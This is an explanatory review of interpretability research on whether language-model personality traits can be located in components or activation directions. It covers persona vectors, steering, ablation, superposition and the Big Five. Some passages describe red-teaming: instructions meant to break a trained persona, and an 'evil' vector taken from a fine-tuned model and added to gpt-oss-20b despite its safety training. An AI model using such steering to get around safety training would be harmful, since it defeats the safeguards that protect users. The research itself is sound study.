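# Can a language model's personality be localized to specific internal components?

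## What it would mean to locate a personality trait

A large language model is a neural network that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word or word fragment. The models behind chatbots also have recognizable manners. One is warm and chatty, another is dry and careful, and a bad update can make a model flatter or threaten its users. *This Is So Claude!* (Loi, 2026) starts from the observation that users call an unfamiliar response typical of Claude, Anthropic's assistant, before they have any theory of what Claude is.

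Researchers can inspect and change every number inside a model whose files are public, so they have looked for the source of its personality. If some part of the network makes a model warm, honest or sycophantic (inclined to agree with the user whatever the facts), an engineer could monitor that part, turn it down or remove it. If the trait comes from the whole network at once, changing it is harder and more likely to have side effects. Whether a trait can be localized also depends on what counts as a part, because a trait can correspond to one simple pattern of activity that still involves thousands of units.

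### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models use a design called the transformer, which *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) explains plainly. The model first splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and an embedding matrix turns each token into a vector, a list of several thousand numbers. The vector passes through a stack of layers, and each layer changes it a little. After the last layer, an unembedding matrix converts the result into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The system samples one token, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

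Every layer has an attention part and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron, also called a feed-forward network). Attention moves information between positions in the text, using several heads that work in parallel. For each token, a head computes a key, which works like an index entry, and a value, which holds the information. At a later token, the head computes a query, compares it with the earlier keys, and brings in each value in proportion to how well its key matches. The MLP processes each position separately. Given the text "Michael Jordan plays", an attention head carries information about "Michael" to the position of "Jordan". MLP layers then combine the two names and add information about the player stored in their weights. Another head moves this information to the last position, where the model predicts "basketball".

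Neither part replaces the vector that comes in. Each adds its output to it, as the survey *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026) writes in two lines, here in simplified notation:

x′ = x + attention(x)

x″ = x′ + MLP(x′)

Researchers call this running vector the residual stream. At any layer, it equals the token's embedding plus everything that earlier heads and MLPs have added. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) treats this decomposition as central to interpretability research. Researchers can use it to ask how much of some quantity in the stream came from a particular head.

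The neuron is a smaller unit. An MLP multiplies its input vector by a weight matrix to produce a longer vector, typically four times as long, applies a simple nonlinear function to every entry, and multiplies by a second matrix to restore the original length. *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025) defines a neuron as one entry of the longer vector and counts it as firing when its value is positive.

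All of these parts involve two kinds of numbers, weights and activations. Training sets the weights, which then stay the same from one conversation to the next. The network computes activations from the text it is processing. For an 11-token text, it passes 11 vectors through the same weights and produces 11 different sets of activations. Researchers can therefore look for a trait in the weights, as a lasting property of the model, or in the activations, as something that happens during a particular reply.

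### What counts as personality

Psychologists since Gordon Allport in the 1930s have treated a trait as a tendency that shows up across situations, even when the outward behavior differs. An agreeable person might reassure a friend in one setting and propose a compromise in another. *From Representations to Behaviors* (Zhang, Wang and Su, 2026) applies this idea to language models. By this standard, a model that sounds kind in reply to one type of prompt has not yet shown a trait.

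Much of the research uses the Big Five, the standard set of broad human traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. The easy way to measure them is to give the model a questionnaire written for people. The alternative is to ask the model ordinary questions and have a second model, the judge, score its responses. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) uses a judge that rates each response from 0 to 100 on a trait such as evil or sycophancy, and on the same scale for coherence, meaning whether the text still makes sense. If the question is what to do with a neighbor's lost wallet, a response that recommends keeping the cash and returning the empty wallet would score high on evil. The judge's scores agreed closely with those of human raters, though any judge model can have biases of its own.

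Questionnaires look much worse as a guide to behavior. In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models a Big Five inventory and then four behavioral tasks that tested risk-taking, sycophancy, honesty and implicit bias. Of 88 combinations of model, task and trait, three showed a statistically significant correlation, and only one of those was in the direction theory predicts. Broad traits predict specific acts weakly in humans too, with correlations that rarely exceed 0.20. Questions about a specific intended behavior did better. On the three tasks other than implicit bias, the answers correlated with what the model then did at about 0.40, roughly the human level, as long as the questions and task were in the same conversation.

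Trait measurements also depend on how the questions are worded. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) compares direct questions with scenario questions aimed at the same dimensions, and finds that the two formats rank the models in unrelated orders (mean correlation −0.067). A component that shifts a model's questionnaire answers may therefore have little to do with how the model treats people.

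### Prompted and trained-in character

A persona is a whole character with many traits, and a model can take one on in two ways. A user or developer can ask for it in the prompt ("answer as a sarcastic assistant"). This leaves the weights unchanged, and the persona exists only in the activations that the model computes from the instruction and its own earlier replies. A developer can also train the persona into the model, which changes the weights so that the model shows it without being asked.

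In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) compared how well personas hold up when they come from a prompt, from training, or from steering, which means adding a chosen vector to the activations while the model generates text. They used three small open models and 11 personas, including a sarcastic, a loving and a malicious one. For each persona they wrote about ten first-person statements of character. They trained the model to prefer responses that a larger model had written in that character, then trained it further on texts in which it described itself or conversed with itself. They then tried to break the character with added instructions, such as to ignore any role-play and respond as its real identity, and had a separate classifier guess the persona from each response. Prompted personas often collapsed into a generic helpful assistant. Steered personas held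 up better in two of the models and poorly in the third. Trained personas held up best on average.

In a harder variant, the original, untrained model wrote the first reply, and the trained model wrote the next one after the request "Tell me more". The classifier's scores for recognizing the right persona, where 1 is perfect, were 0.95, 0.86 and 0.95 for the three fully trained models. When training left out the self-description stage, the scores were 0.79, 0.66 and 0.84.

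How deeply a model adopts a persona can affect its values as well as its tone. Beckmann and Butlin point to work in which a helpful assistant playing Voldemort still refuses harmful requests, while a model with a deeply induced Voldemort persona does not. They reserve the word "persona" for a stable profile that someone can recognize again later, and treat much role-play as a thin layer on top of a persona. So a search that uses prompts to elicit a trait might find the mechanisms for following role-play instructions and miss whatever sustains the model's default character.

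Changing a model's weights can nevertheless have the same effect as steering its activations. Beckmann and Butlin note that a light form of fine-tuning (further training on a small dataset) can learn to add one constant vector to the residual stream, which shifts the activations in a single direction, just as steering with that vector does.

### Six candidate places and four tests

Researchers have searched for personality traits at several levels of a model. The coarsest is a layer or a band of neighboring layers. Within a layer, a trait might be located in particular attention heads. *Steering at the Source* (2026) singles out heads 3, 5 and 28 in layer 20 of Qwen2.5-7B for their contribution to persona. Other candidates are a set of neurons, which *DPN-LE* (2026) selects by comparing activations on text high and low in a trait, and a scattered subset of the weights. All of these are components,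 meaning parts of the model that someone could delete from its file.

Directions and sparse features are a different kind of thing, which Feldhus and Kopf would class as abstractions. A direction is a vector in the space of activations, and the network's state can lie more or less far along it. The best-known examples are persona vectors, the average activation on responses that show a trait minus the average on responses that suppress it. A sparse feature is one entry in the dictionary of a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites activations as a sum of a few active entries. A direction is a combination of components that a researcher computes, so it is not itself a part of the network's architecture.

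Whatever the candidate, four kinds of evidence bear on whether the trait is really there.

If a trait is located in a component, that component's activity should indicate the trait. Zhang and colleagues wrote 500 pairs of short reactions. Each pair was set in one situation, with one reaction high in a trait and the other low. The feature they chose for conscientiousness was active on 347 of the high reactions and 31 of the low ones. After they rewrote the texts with different words and syntax, the counts were 349 and 20, so the feature does not simply follow vocabulary. But this is a correlation, which doesn't show that the feature causes conscientious behavior.

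Changing the component should produce the trait. Researchers usually test this by steering, where adding a good candidate vector strengthens the trait and subtracting it weakens the trait. Zhang and colleagues found that features with similar reading statistics could have very different effects under steering, so passing the reading test does not guarantee passing this one. Loi warns that a vector might produce warm phrases and elaborate framing in casual chat, yet have no effect in a disagreement, a technical explanation or a terse answer. It would then control only a style of presentation that resembles the trait.

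If a trait is located in a particular component, removing that component, which researchers call ablation, should abolish the trait. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) applies this test to abilities rather than traits. It finds strong localization for four capabilities across six models, and in the larger models, switching off the five attention heads most specific to a task causes especially large losses on that task. Steering doesn't show that a trait depends on a component, because an engineer can make a model rude through a component that its ordinary rudeness never depends on. A trait that survives ablation may still normally depend on the removed component, since other parts of the network may take over its job.

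An intervention on a trait should leave the model's other abilities intact. Otherwise, deleting half the layers would pass the removal test for sarcasm, because it abolishes sarcasm along with everything else. Steering at high strength also damages other abilities. Maiya and colleagues had a judge compare trained-in characters with steered ones for coherence, and the judge preferred the trained version in 78%, 94% and 82% of cases for the three models. One steered "sarcastic" response about vaccines had degenerated into long hyphenated strings in capitals. Zhang and colleagues report the share of valid answers next to every trait score, because strong intervention can leave only a handful of usable responses, too few for the trait score to mean much.

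### Superposition

A personality trait would be easiest to locate if it had its own neuron, but a single neuron can respond to several different things. Neuroscientists once joked about a "grandmother cell" that responds only to one's grandmother. The nearest real candidate, described in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026), was famous for responding to pictures of the actress Jennifer Aniston, but it also responded to Lisa Kudrow, her co-star in *Friends*. Neurons in language models behave similarly. For example, one may fire for city names, date formats, programming tokens and proper names (*From Approximation to Emergence*, 2026). Researchers call such neurons polysemantic.

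The leading explanation is superposition, in which a network can represent more concepts than it has dimensions by giving each concept a direction and letting the directions overlap slightly. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, produced the effect in tiny networks that had to store five concepts in two dimensions. When many concepts were active at once, the network kept the two most important, at right angles, and dropped the other three. When each concept was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, as two pairs pointing opposite ways. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. The overlap causes interference, in which one active concept looks like a weak signal of its neighbors. The number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, so a space with thousands of dimensions has room for far more concepts.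 Elhage and colleagues said they did not know how much of this carries over to real networks.

A color example from Ivanitskiy and colleagues shows why rarity matters. It represents three colors with two numbers, putting red at (1, 0), green at (−1/2, √3/2) and blue at (−1/2, −√3/2). A dark red, with only one third of full red, lands on the point (1/3, 0). A salmon with full red, two thirds green and two thirds blue lands on the same point, because the green and blue parts cancel most of the red, so the code is ambiguous. If at most two of the three colors may appear together, salmon is excluded and each remaining point represents only one mixture.

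Personality traits fit this theory imperfectly because it works best for concepts that are rarely active, whereas a default trait such as politeness affects nearly every reply. *From Approximation to Emergence* suggests that frequently active features may need directions that overlap less with others. If so, traits could be easier to isolate than most concepts, but only measurements on real models can settle this conjecture.

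### A worked example

Suppose a residual stream has four coordinates and a trait corresponds to the direction v = (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5). This vector has length 1 because the squares of its entries add up to 4 × 0.25 = 1. Projecting a state onto v measures how much of the trait the state contains. The projection is the sum of the products of matching entries, so for the state (1, 1, 1, 1) it is 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 2.

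Setting one coordinate to zero changes the state to (0, 1, 1, 1) and lowers the projection to 1.5. Zeroing any other coordinate instead would lower it by the same amount. The trait is a single, definite direction, but it isn't located in any one coordinate. If it were spread equally across 4,096 coordinates, deleting one would remove 1/4,096 of the trait, far too little to notice in a model's behavior.

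Removing the direction works differently from removing coordinates. Suppose the state also carries some unrelated information along (1, −1, 0, 0), which is perpendicular to v. The combined state is (2, 0, 1, 1), and its projection onto v is still 2. Subtracting 2 × v leaves (1, −1, 0, 0), which removes the trait and keeps the other information intact. Zeroing the first coordinate instead gives (0, 0, 1, 1), which keeps half the trait and destroys all the unrelated information. Zeroing the third or fourth removes only a quarter of the trait, and zeroing the second, which is already 0, changes nothing. An experimenter who deleted coordinates one at a time would never remove the whole trait and might conclude that it has no location, even though subtracting the projection onto v removes it completely.

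Whether individual coordinates mean anything depends on where they are in the network. Elhage and colleagues point out that one could rotate the axes of the residual stream and adjust the surrounding weights to match without changing what the model computes. A suitable rotation would make v a coordinate axis and put the trait in a single number, so which residual-stream coordinate holds a trait depends on an arbitrary choice of axes. Inside an MLP, the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately. This makes the neuron axes special, so it makes sense to ask whether a single neuron carries a trait.

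The stream is a sum, so the projection of 2 is the total of what the embedding and each earlier head and MLP contributed along v. One head may have supplied nearly all of it, or two hundred components may have supplied 0.01 each. The state looks the same in both cases, but an engineer could find one part to edit only in the first. "Spread out" can therefore mean that a direction involves many coordinates or that many components contribute to it, and evidence for one is not evidence for the other.

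### What the answer could look like

The search could end in several ways. A single head or neuron might carry the trait and pass all four tests. A few components might carry it together, as the five-head result for capabilities makes plausible. The trait might also correspond to one direction that many components build up. Engineers could then monitor and steer it, but there would be no single part to remove. Or the trait might have no compact form. It could be several directions at once, a curved region of activation space, a pattern that changes over the course of a reply, or something the weights and the prompt produce together.

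The character could still be real under that last outcome. Loi argues that a character is primarily a pattern of behavioral dispositions that lets people predict how a system will respond in new cases. Experienced listeners can recognize an unfamiliar guitar solo as being in David Gilmour's style, and the style is real whether or not anything compact in the guitarist's brain produces it. The causes of a model's character may likewise be distributed, depend on context in complicated ways, or lie partly in the conversation. Loi accepts that "character" would only be a grand name for recurring similar responses unless it yields predictions about new cases that someone can check independently.

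Some traits may fail that check before anyone tries to locate them. Kocielnik and colleagues ran their behavioral tasks under matched settings with and without a questionnaire earlier in the conversation. A model's implicit-bias scores in the two conditions correlated at 0.98. For sycophancy, or how far a model gave way to the user, the correlation was −0.02, so the settings that made a model more sycophantic without the questionnaire did not reliably do so with it.

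## Trait directions in the residual stream

The most common way to search for a trait is to look for a direction in the residual stream. Finding one locates the trait in activation space at a particular layer, but doesn't identify the components that produced the direction. Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025) nearly automated the search in *Persona Vectors*. Their procedure takes a short description of a trait and returns one vector for each layer, and other groups have since reused it on dozens of traits.

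### From a description to a vector

Sun and Zhang (2026), in *Persona Vectors in Games*, applied the procedure to altruism in Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. They described altruistic responses as ones that put other people's benefit first, often to the speaker's disadvantage. A stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, then wrote 50 moral dilemmas on topics like charitable giving and helping coworkers. Sun and Zhang combined each dilemma with five prefixes that encourage altruism and five that discourage it, which made 500 prompts.

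The next step is to filter the responses, because a model sometimes gives a generous answer even with a selfish prefix, which would blur the contrast. GPT-4.1-mini rated every response from 0 to 100 for altruism. Sun and Zhang kept a pair only if the response to the encouraging prompt scored at least 50 and the other response scored below 50. Moskvoretskii and colleagues also set a threshold of 50 for coherence, which matters most for partly trained models that can barely write coherent text.

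The researchers then record the model's activations on the remaining responses and, at each layer, average them over all the tokens of a response. They average because, as *SYNC* (2026) explains, the response as a whole carries a persona. For models that reason at length before answering, *Do LLMs Experience an Internal Polylogue?* (2026) averages only over the tokens that come after the reasoning. Each response is now a single vector per layer, and the persona vector is the difference between two means:

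v = mean(h⁺) − mean(h⁻)

Here h⁺ is the average activation over responses that show the trait, and h⁻ is the average over responses that don't. Subtracting h⁻ from h⁺ cancels whatever the two sets share, such as question topics and chat format. Any other difference between the sets stays in the vector v along with the trait. If the altruistic responses also tend to be longer or more emotional, v will point partly toward length and emotion.

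To steer the model, researchers add a multiple of v to the residual stream at one layer while the model generates text:

h ← h + αv

The coefficient α sets the strength, and a negative α pushes away from the trait. Activations differ in size between layers and between stages of training, so a given α can be a gentle push in one place and a violent one in another. Moskvoretskii and colleagues therefore divide v by its own length ‖v‖ and multiply it by μ, the average length of the activations at that layer:

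h ← h + c · μ · v / ‖v‖

With c = 0.5, a value they often used, the added vector is half as long as a typical activation.

Researchers have to search for the best layer and steering strength because no formula gives them. Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026), in *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, tried layers 16 and 20 with whole-number coefficients from 1 to 5. They chose the combination with the strongest trait expression among those whose coherence averaged at least 75 out of 100, then refined the coefficient in steps of 0.1. Middle and later layers usually work best, though the best layer varies by model.

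### A small numerical example

Suppose a layer has three coordinates and two questions pass the filter, one about charity and one about work. On the charity question, the altruistic response averages (5, 6, 2) and its counterpart averages (1, 2, 3). On the work question, the averages are (3, 4, 8) and (1, 0, 7), respectively.

The mean of the altruistic responses is (4, 5, 5) and the mean of the others is (1, 1, 5), so v = (3, 4, 0). The third coordinate, which mostly tracks the topic (low for charity, high for work), cancels out in the subtraction. The length of v is √(9 + 16) = 5.

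Steering a new activation, (2, 1, 6), with α = 0.5 adds (1.5, 2, 0) and gives (3.5, 3, 6). The change in the activation's projection onto v scaled to length 1, which is (0.6, 0.8, 0), shows how far it moved toward the trait. The projection rises from 1.2 + 0.8 = 2 to 2.1 + 2.4 = 4.5. With the second steering formula, a layer whose activations have an average length of 10 would need c = 0.25 to move the activation by the same amount.

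### Testing the vectors on behavior

Adding any large vector disturbs a model, so a change in behavior might come from the disturbance alone. Moskvoretskii and colleagues tested for this with two kinds of control vector, applied at the same layer and strength as the real one. One was a random direction. For the other, they took the same responses, shuffled which ones counted as showing the trait, and recomputed the difference. Both controls had effects near zero, while the real vectors had effects three to ten times as large. On sycophancy, the controls mostly lowered the score, while the real vector raised it by as much as 42.5 points.

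Sun and Zhang measured the model's decisions as well as judges' ratings. In the Dictator Game, the model receives $100 and decides how much to give to another player, who has no say. Without steering, it gave $15 on average. With the altruism vector at α = 3, it gave up to $55. Its reasoning also changed. The word "utility" appeared 1.5 times per response at α = −3 and 0.02 times at α = 3.

But steering did not always change the model's words and choices by the same amount, or even in the same direction. In a game about making amends for a loss of $100, raising α from 0 to 5 tripled the altruism ratings but increased the amount offered by only half. In several games, including one in which the other player had betrayed the model's trust, steering with a forgiveness vector raised the forgiveness ratings but made the choices less forgiving. The model wrote warmly about rebuilding confidence,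 then sent a cautious $30 or so. This is close to Loi's worry that a vector might control a style of presentation that merely resembles the trait.

Subtracting the altruism vector, the closest these experiments come to a removal test, also worked poorly. The model's choices became slightly more selfish as α fell to −2, but at more negative values its offers rose again in two of the games. Projections onto the vector were about the same with selfish prefixes as with no prefix. Sun and Zhang suggest that the model may be self-interested by default, or that selfishness may lie along a different direction from altruism.

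Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, steered Llama 3.1 8B toward 50 behaviors and compared the results with asking for each behavior in the prompt. For personality traits, steering scored 90.8 out of 100 and prompting 87.9. For public figures such as Marie Curie, steering scored 51.4 and prompting 89.1. Steering seems much better suited to a disposition like extraversion than to imitating Curie, which requires facts about her life and work that a single vector apparently can't supply.

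However, steering had large side effects. Across all trials in that study, coherence averaged 49.3 with steering and about 88 with prompting, and relevance to the question fell from around 80 to 44.0. As the steering coefficient increased, trait expression rose to a peak and then declined, while coherence fell throughout. Bas and Novak also found that the gap between the positive and negative examples did not predict how well a vector steered (correlation −0.045), so each vector has to be tested to find out whether it works.

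Subbiah and colleagues found similarly uneven results across 36 preferences about writing style. In both of their models, vectors for formal tone and rhetorical questions worked well, but those for rhyme and screenplay format worked badly. They point out that the styles that failed tend to affect only some parts of a text, such as the ends of lines. This fits the method, which averages over every token and so favors qualities that are present throughout. Many vectors also had weaker effects when the task changed from answering general questions to writing summaries or emails, so the directions may reflect the original task as well as the style.

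### Big Five directions in a 70-billion-parameter model

A persona vector comes from a contrast between two extremes. Frising and Balcells (2025), in *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs*, wanted directions that track degrees of a trait. They had Llama 3.3 70B fill in a 50-item Big Five questionnaire as each of 406 fictional characters from series and books such as *Game of Thrones* and *Harry Potter*. The model disagreed with "I feel little concern for others" as Tony Soprano, citing his loyalty to family and friends, and strongly agreed as Logan Roy of *Succession*. This gave each character five trait scores and a set of explanations that served as a description.

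Frising and Balcells then gave the model these descriptions, asked it ten ordinary questions in character, and recorded its activations. For each trait and layer, they averaged the activations of all characters with the same score and fitted a linear regression:

s = w · a + b

Here s is the trait score, a is the averaged activation, b is a constant, and the vector w is the trait direction. The five directions were nearly perpendicular to one another.

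The detection test used adjectives that psychologists associate positively or negatively with each trait. The model was prompted to answer in line with an adjective, and its activations were projected onto the directions. The projections clearly separated positive from negative adjectives, especially in the middle and later layers, so the directions respond to more than the questionnaire items. However, the characters' scores came from the same model, and the adjectives test its personality vocabulary. Neither the scores nor the adjectives show that the directions track how the model behaves without an assigned character.

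Steering worked on a forced-choice test in which the model read ten statements, five extraverted ("I make friends easily") and five introverted ("I don't talk a lot"), and picked the five that fit it best. As the steering coefficient rose from −0.4 to 0.4, its picks switched in steps from introverted to extraverted. Outside that range, the model produced gibberish. Directions fitted to activations averaged over the prompt steered most reliably, while those fitted to activations at the prompt's last token failed. When the prompt described an extraverted character, steering had no effect at any strength.

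Frising and Balcells saw little change from steering on open-ended questions, such as a request to describe a difficult decision. They read the outputs but did not score them, so they could have missed a modest effect. They suggest that the scenario may override steering, or that a trait may occupy several dimensions instead of a single direction.

Another possible explanation is that they added the vector only at the last token of the prompt, so it could affect the rest of the response only indirectly. Blas, Jia and Ferrara (2026), in *Psychological Steering of Large Language Models*, added their vectors at every token of the response and got much stronger results in open-ended text. They tested 14 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. For each Big Five trait, they collected 500 first-person statements that express it and 500 that express its opposite, and used the difference between the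 two sets' mean activations as the vector. They then increased the steering strength until the text stopped being fluent.

The test questions described situations, such as coming across children throwing rocks at a tied-up dog, and asked what the model would do. Steering beat an established prompting method in 11 of the 14 models, by 3.6% to 16.4%. Using both together beat using either alone in 13 models. Adding the vector only at every second token weakened the effect, and adding it at every third or fourth weakened it further. This supports the idea that Frising and Balcells intervened too briefly, although the two studies differ in other ways, including model size. Blas and colleagues also limited responses to 64 tokens and started each one with "I would", so they measured short statements of intent.

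Blas and colleagues also compared several ways of computing a vector, and the text used seems to matter more than the method. The difference of means over whole statements produced the strongest steering in 89.5% of open-ended comparisons, while vectors from regression classifiers did so in about 2% or fewer. The classifiers used activations from "Yes" and "No" answers to questions about the statements, and a difference of means computed from those same answers produced the strongest steering in only 1.2% of comparisons.

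These results favor locating a Big Five trait in a direction that can be used both to detect the trait and to influence it. Steering along the direction changes the trait roughly in proportion to the steering strength. In 89% of the cases Blas and colleagues analyzed, a linear fit explained at least 85% of the variation in the target trait. Other traits often changed as well.

### A map of 53 traits

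Most studies cover only a handful of traits. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (Zeng, Emami and Choi, 2026) reports persona vectors for 53 traits in two open models, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. The traits fall into four domains: 17 concern how a clinician talks to a patient, 19 are generic (including the Big Five), eight describe a teacher of young children, and nine are agentic, or related to working on tasks, such as being resourceful or goal-oriented.

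Zeng and colleagues classify a trait using two numbers. The baseline B is the trait's average score without steering, on a scale of 0 to 100. The gain Δ is how much the score rises when α goes from 0 to 2.5, averaged over the layers they tried.

- A trait is natural if B is at least 70 and Δ is at most 10. The model already shows it, and steering adds little.
- It is steerable if B is below 70 and Δ is at least 10, with a rising trend in at least one layer.
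- It is intractable if B is below 70 and Δ is at most 10, or if the method can't produce a usable vector.

| Domain | Model | Natural | Steerable | Intractable | Mean gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician | Qwen3-8B | 6 | 10 | 1 | 18.4 |
| Clinician | gpt-oss-20b | 6 | 10 | 1 | 11.6 |
| Generic | Qwen3-8B | 3 | 16 | 0 | 21.4 |
| Generic | gpt-oss-20b | 7 | 7 | 4, plus evil | 11.3 |
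| Elementary teaching | Qwen3-8B | 6 | 2 | 0 | 8.1 |
| Elementary teaching | gpt-oss-20b | 7 | 1 | 0 | 3.7 |
| Agentic | Qwen3-8B | 9 | 0 | 0 | 3.8 |
| Agentic | gpt-oss-20b | 9 | 0 | 0 | 2.4 |

The natural traits are mostly ones a developer would want. A psychologist who had not seen the results marked seven of the 17 clinician traits as desirable. Six of the seven, including empathy and trustworthiness, were natural in both models. The other, an exploratory stance, was steerable, and the psychologist had called it desirable only in moderation. Steering had the largest effects on exaggerated or unwanted styles. In Qwen3-8B, it raised hyperbole by 42 points, impoliteness by 41 and hallucination by 39.

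The exact cutoffs matter little. Moving the baseline cutoff by 5 points in either direction changed no labels, and moving the gain cutoff by 5 changed at most ten labels per model. The best layer was most often layer 20 in Qwen3-8B and layer 15 in gpt-oss-20b.

"Intractable" means that the procedure failed to extract a direction, though the model may still have one. gpt-oss-20b refused to write evil responses, so the procedure had none to subtract from. Zeng and colleagues took a version that someone else had fine-tuned to give less weight to honesty and consent, extracted an evil vector from it, and added that vector to the original model. At layer 14, the evil score reached about 62. The score varied widely between responses, partly because the model sometimes wrote in its reasoning that it was heading toward harmful content and then avoided it.

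### Whether a ceiling explains the agentic traits

All nine agentic traits counted as natural in both models, with mean gains from steering of only 3.8 and 2.4 points. Zeng and colleagues conclude that these traits belong to the models' default way of working and are not separate dimensions that steering can turn up. A simpler explanation is that the scale stops at 100, so a trait with a baseline of 92 can gain at most 8 points, and no vector could make it count as steerable. Zeng and colleagues had predicted "limited steering headroom" for this domain.

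The rest of the results are also consistent with a ceiling effect. Across both models, optimism in gpt-oss-20b was the only trait with a baseline of 70 or above that was labeled steerable. It started at 76.0 and gained 10.3, though it meets none of the three definitions. High baselines almost always coincide with small gains, as they would if the top of the scale were limiting the gains.

A ceiling can't explain the results for every natural trait, because it can only keep a score from rising. When Zeng and colleagues steered gpt-oss-20b toward humor, its humor score fell by 27 points, and steering it toward emotional containment (staying calm in the face of a patient's distress) lowered that score by 15. Perhaps the steering vectors damaged the text, or perhaps they represented something other than the model's default behavior.

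The obvious test is to subtract the resourcefulness vector, since a score near 100 has plenty of room to fall. If the model then gave up easily, that would show the direction controls the trait after all. If nothing changed, the claim that agentic traits resist steering would be much stronger. Zeng and colleagues did not run negative coefficients systematically, nor did they compare their vectors with random ones. They also used gpt-oss-20b to judge both models, including itself, and the test questions were about what the model would do next in a described situation. A model may therefore score high for resourcefulness by writing a competent plan, even if it would not act that way in practice.

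The flat scores are probably in large part a product of the capped scale, so they are weak evidence about whether these traits have directions. Counting what a model does, such as how many tools it uses on its own initiative, would avoid the cap. The subtitle of *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026), "One Agency Axis, Not Five Traits", suggests that agency can have a direction in a larger model. That paper used different vectors and a different model from the 53-trait map, so its result does not settle what would happen in Qwen3-8B.

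### When the directions form

A language model learns to predict text in pretraining, and developers then turn it into an assistant in post-training. If trait directions appeared only in post-training, they would be a product of the assistant's character. Moskvoretskii and colleagues looked for them at 17 points in the pretraining of OLMo-3-7B, whose developers have published intermediate versions.

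A model that has only been pretrained does not reliably follow instructions, so the usual prompts don't work on it. The researchers instead described a character named Alex, malicious in one version and principled in the other, and had the model continue sentences such as one about Alex finding a neighbor's wallet. They did the same for sycophancy, impoliteness and humor.

The first usable vectors appeared within 0.22% of pretraining, or after about 13 billion of some 6 trillion tokens. The directions could have existed earlier without being detected, because the method needs a model that can write coherent text. At 0.34% of pretraining, the researchers asked how Alex would deal with business competitors. The unsteered model rambled about producing things nobody else could produce, while the steered model proposed killing the competitors.

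During pretraining, evil vectors steered at close to full strength almost as soon as the method began to work, whereas humor was barely steerable even at the end. Moskvoretskii and colleagues suggest that this is because crude malice is common online and easy to imitate, while humor takes more skill with language.

The vectors changed fastest early in pretraining and then settled. The earliest vectors had a cosine similarity of about 0.3 with those at the end of pretraining, on a scale where 1 means identical directions and 0 means perpendicular ones. In a space with thousands of dimensions, two random directions almost always have a cosine very close to 0, so 0.3 is a real but weak resemblance.

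Vectors from early in OLMo-3's pretraining could steer the finished assistant, and vectors from later points generally had a stronger effect. Post-training therefore seems to have kept existing directions, but it changed how strongly the model responds to them. OLMo-3's developers post-trained it in three stages: fine-tuning on example conversations, preference optimization (which uses pairs of responses to make the preferred one more likely), and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. The effect of the evil and sycophantic vectors dropped mainly during preference optimization, and reinforcement learning reduced it only a little more. The impoliteness vector's effect dropped earlier, during fine-tuning, probably because the example conversations were polite.

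Suppression here means that steering along the direction changes the trait score less than before. The direction is still present, and someone who can edit the activations can still use it. This is consistent with Zeng and colleagues' work on gpt-oss-20b. Safety training had blocked the ordinary method of extracting an evil vector, but the model still responded to one they transferred into it.

Results for a second model, Apertus-8B, were similar except for the evil trait. Its earliest published version, at 1.4% of pretraining, already had usable vectors, and those for impoliteness and sycophancy also steered the finished assistant. Evil vectors extracted before the model had trained on 13 trillion of its 15 trillion tokens had almost no effect on the finished assistant. An early direction can therefore stop working later in training, at least for some traits. In OLMo-3, the early vectors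 remained effective but pointed about 70 degrees away from the final vectors for the same trait, so successful steering does not establish that a trait has only one direction.

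## Are trait directions unique, independent and stable?

Trait directions are only partly unique, independent and stable. Two vectors 70 degrees apart can steer OLMo-3 toward the same trait, so it is unclear what it means to say that the trait "is" a direction. People who say so usually assume that only one direction produces the trait, that an engineer can move along it without changing other traits, and that it stays the same whatever character the model is playing.

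### Why different vectors can steer alike

The later layers of a model do not respond equally to every change in the residual stream. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, use this fact to argue that steering can never single out one vector. Their argument concerns the logits, the raw scores that a model gives to every token in its vocabulary before converting them into probabilities. A small push αv to the activation h changes the logits approximately linearly:

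logits(h + αv) ≈ logits(h) + αJv

J is the Jacobian, a matrix of the rates at which each logit changes with each coordinate of the activation. Suppose there is a nonzero vector w for which Jw = 0. Then

J(v + w) = Jv + Jw = Jv

so v and v + w have the same effect on the output, to first order. The same is true of v + βw for any number β. Mathematicians call the set of all such w the null space of J. If it contains anything besides zero, infinitely many vectors steer just as v does, and no one can tell them apart by watching the output.

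Two steering vectors can have the same effect on a model's output even if their cosine similarity is negative. Suppose a model has three coordinates and two logits, and adding (a, b, c) to the coordinates changes the first logit by a + c and the second by b + c. Adding w = (1, 1, −1) then changes neither logit. The steering vectors v = (2, 1, 0) and v − 3w = (−1, −2, 3) therefore both change the logits by 2 and 1, although the cosine between them is −0.48.

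The choice of vector is still constrained, however, because every vector that steers like v must share the part of v that lies outside the null space. Subtracting the projection onto w from either of those two vectors gives this part, (1, 0, 1). A vector such as (0, 3, 0) has a different part outside the null space and changes the logits by 0 and 3. Vectors that steer alike can differ only in the component that the later layers map to zero, and someone who computed J could remove that component before comparing two vectors.

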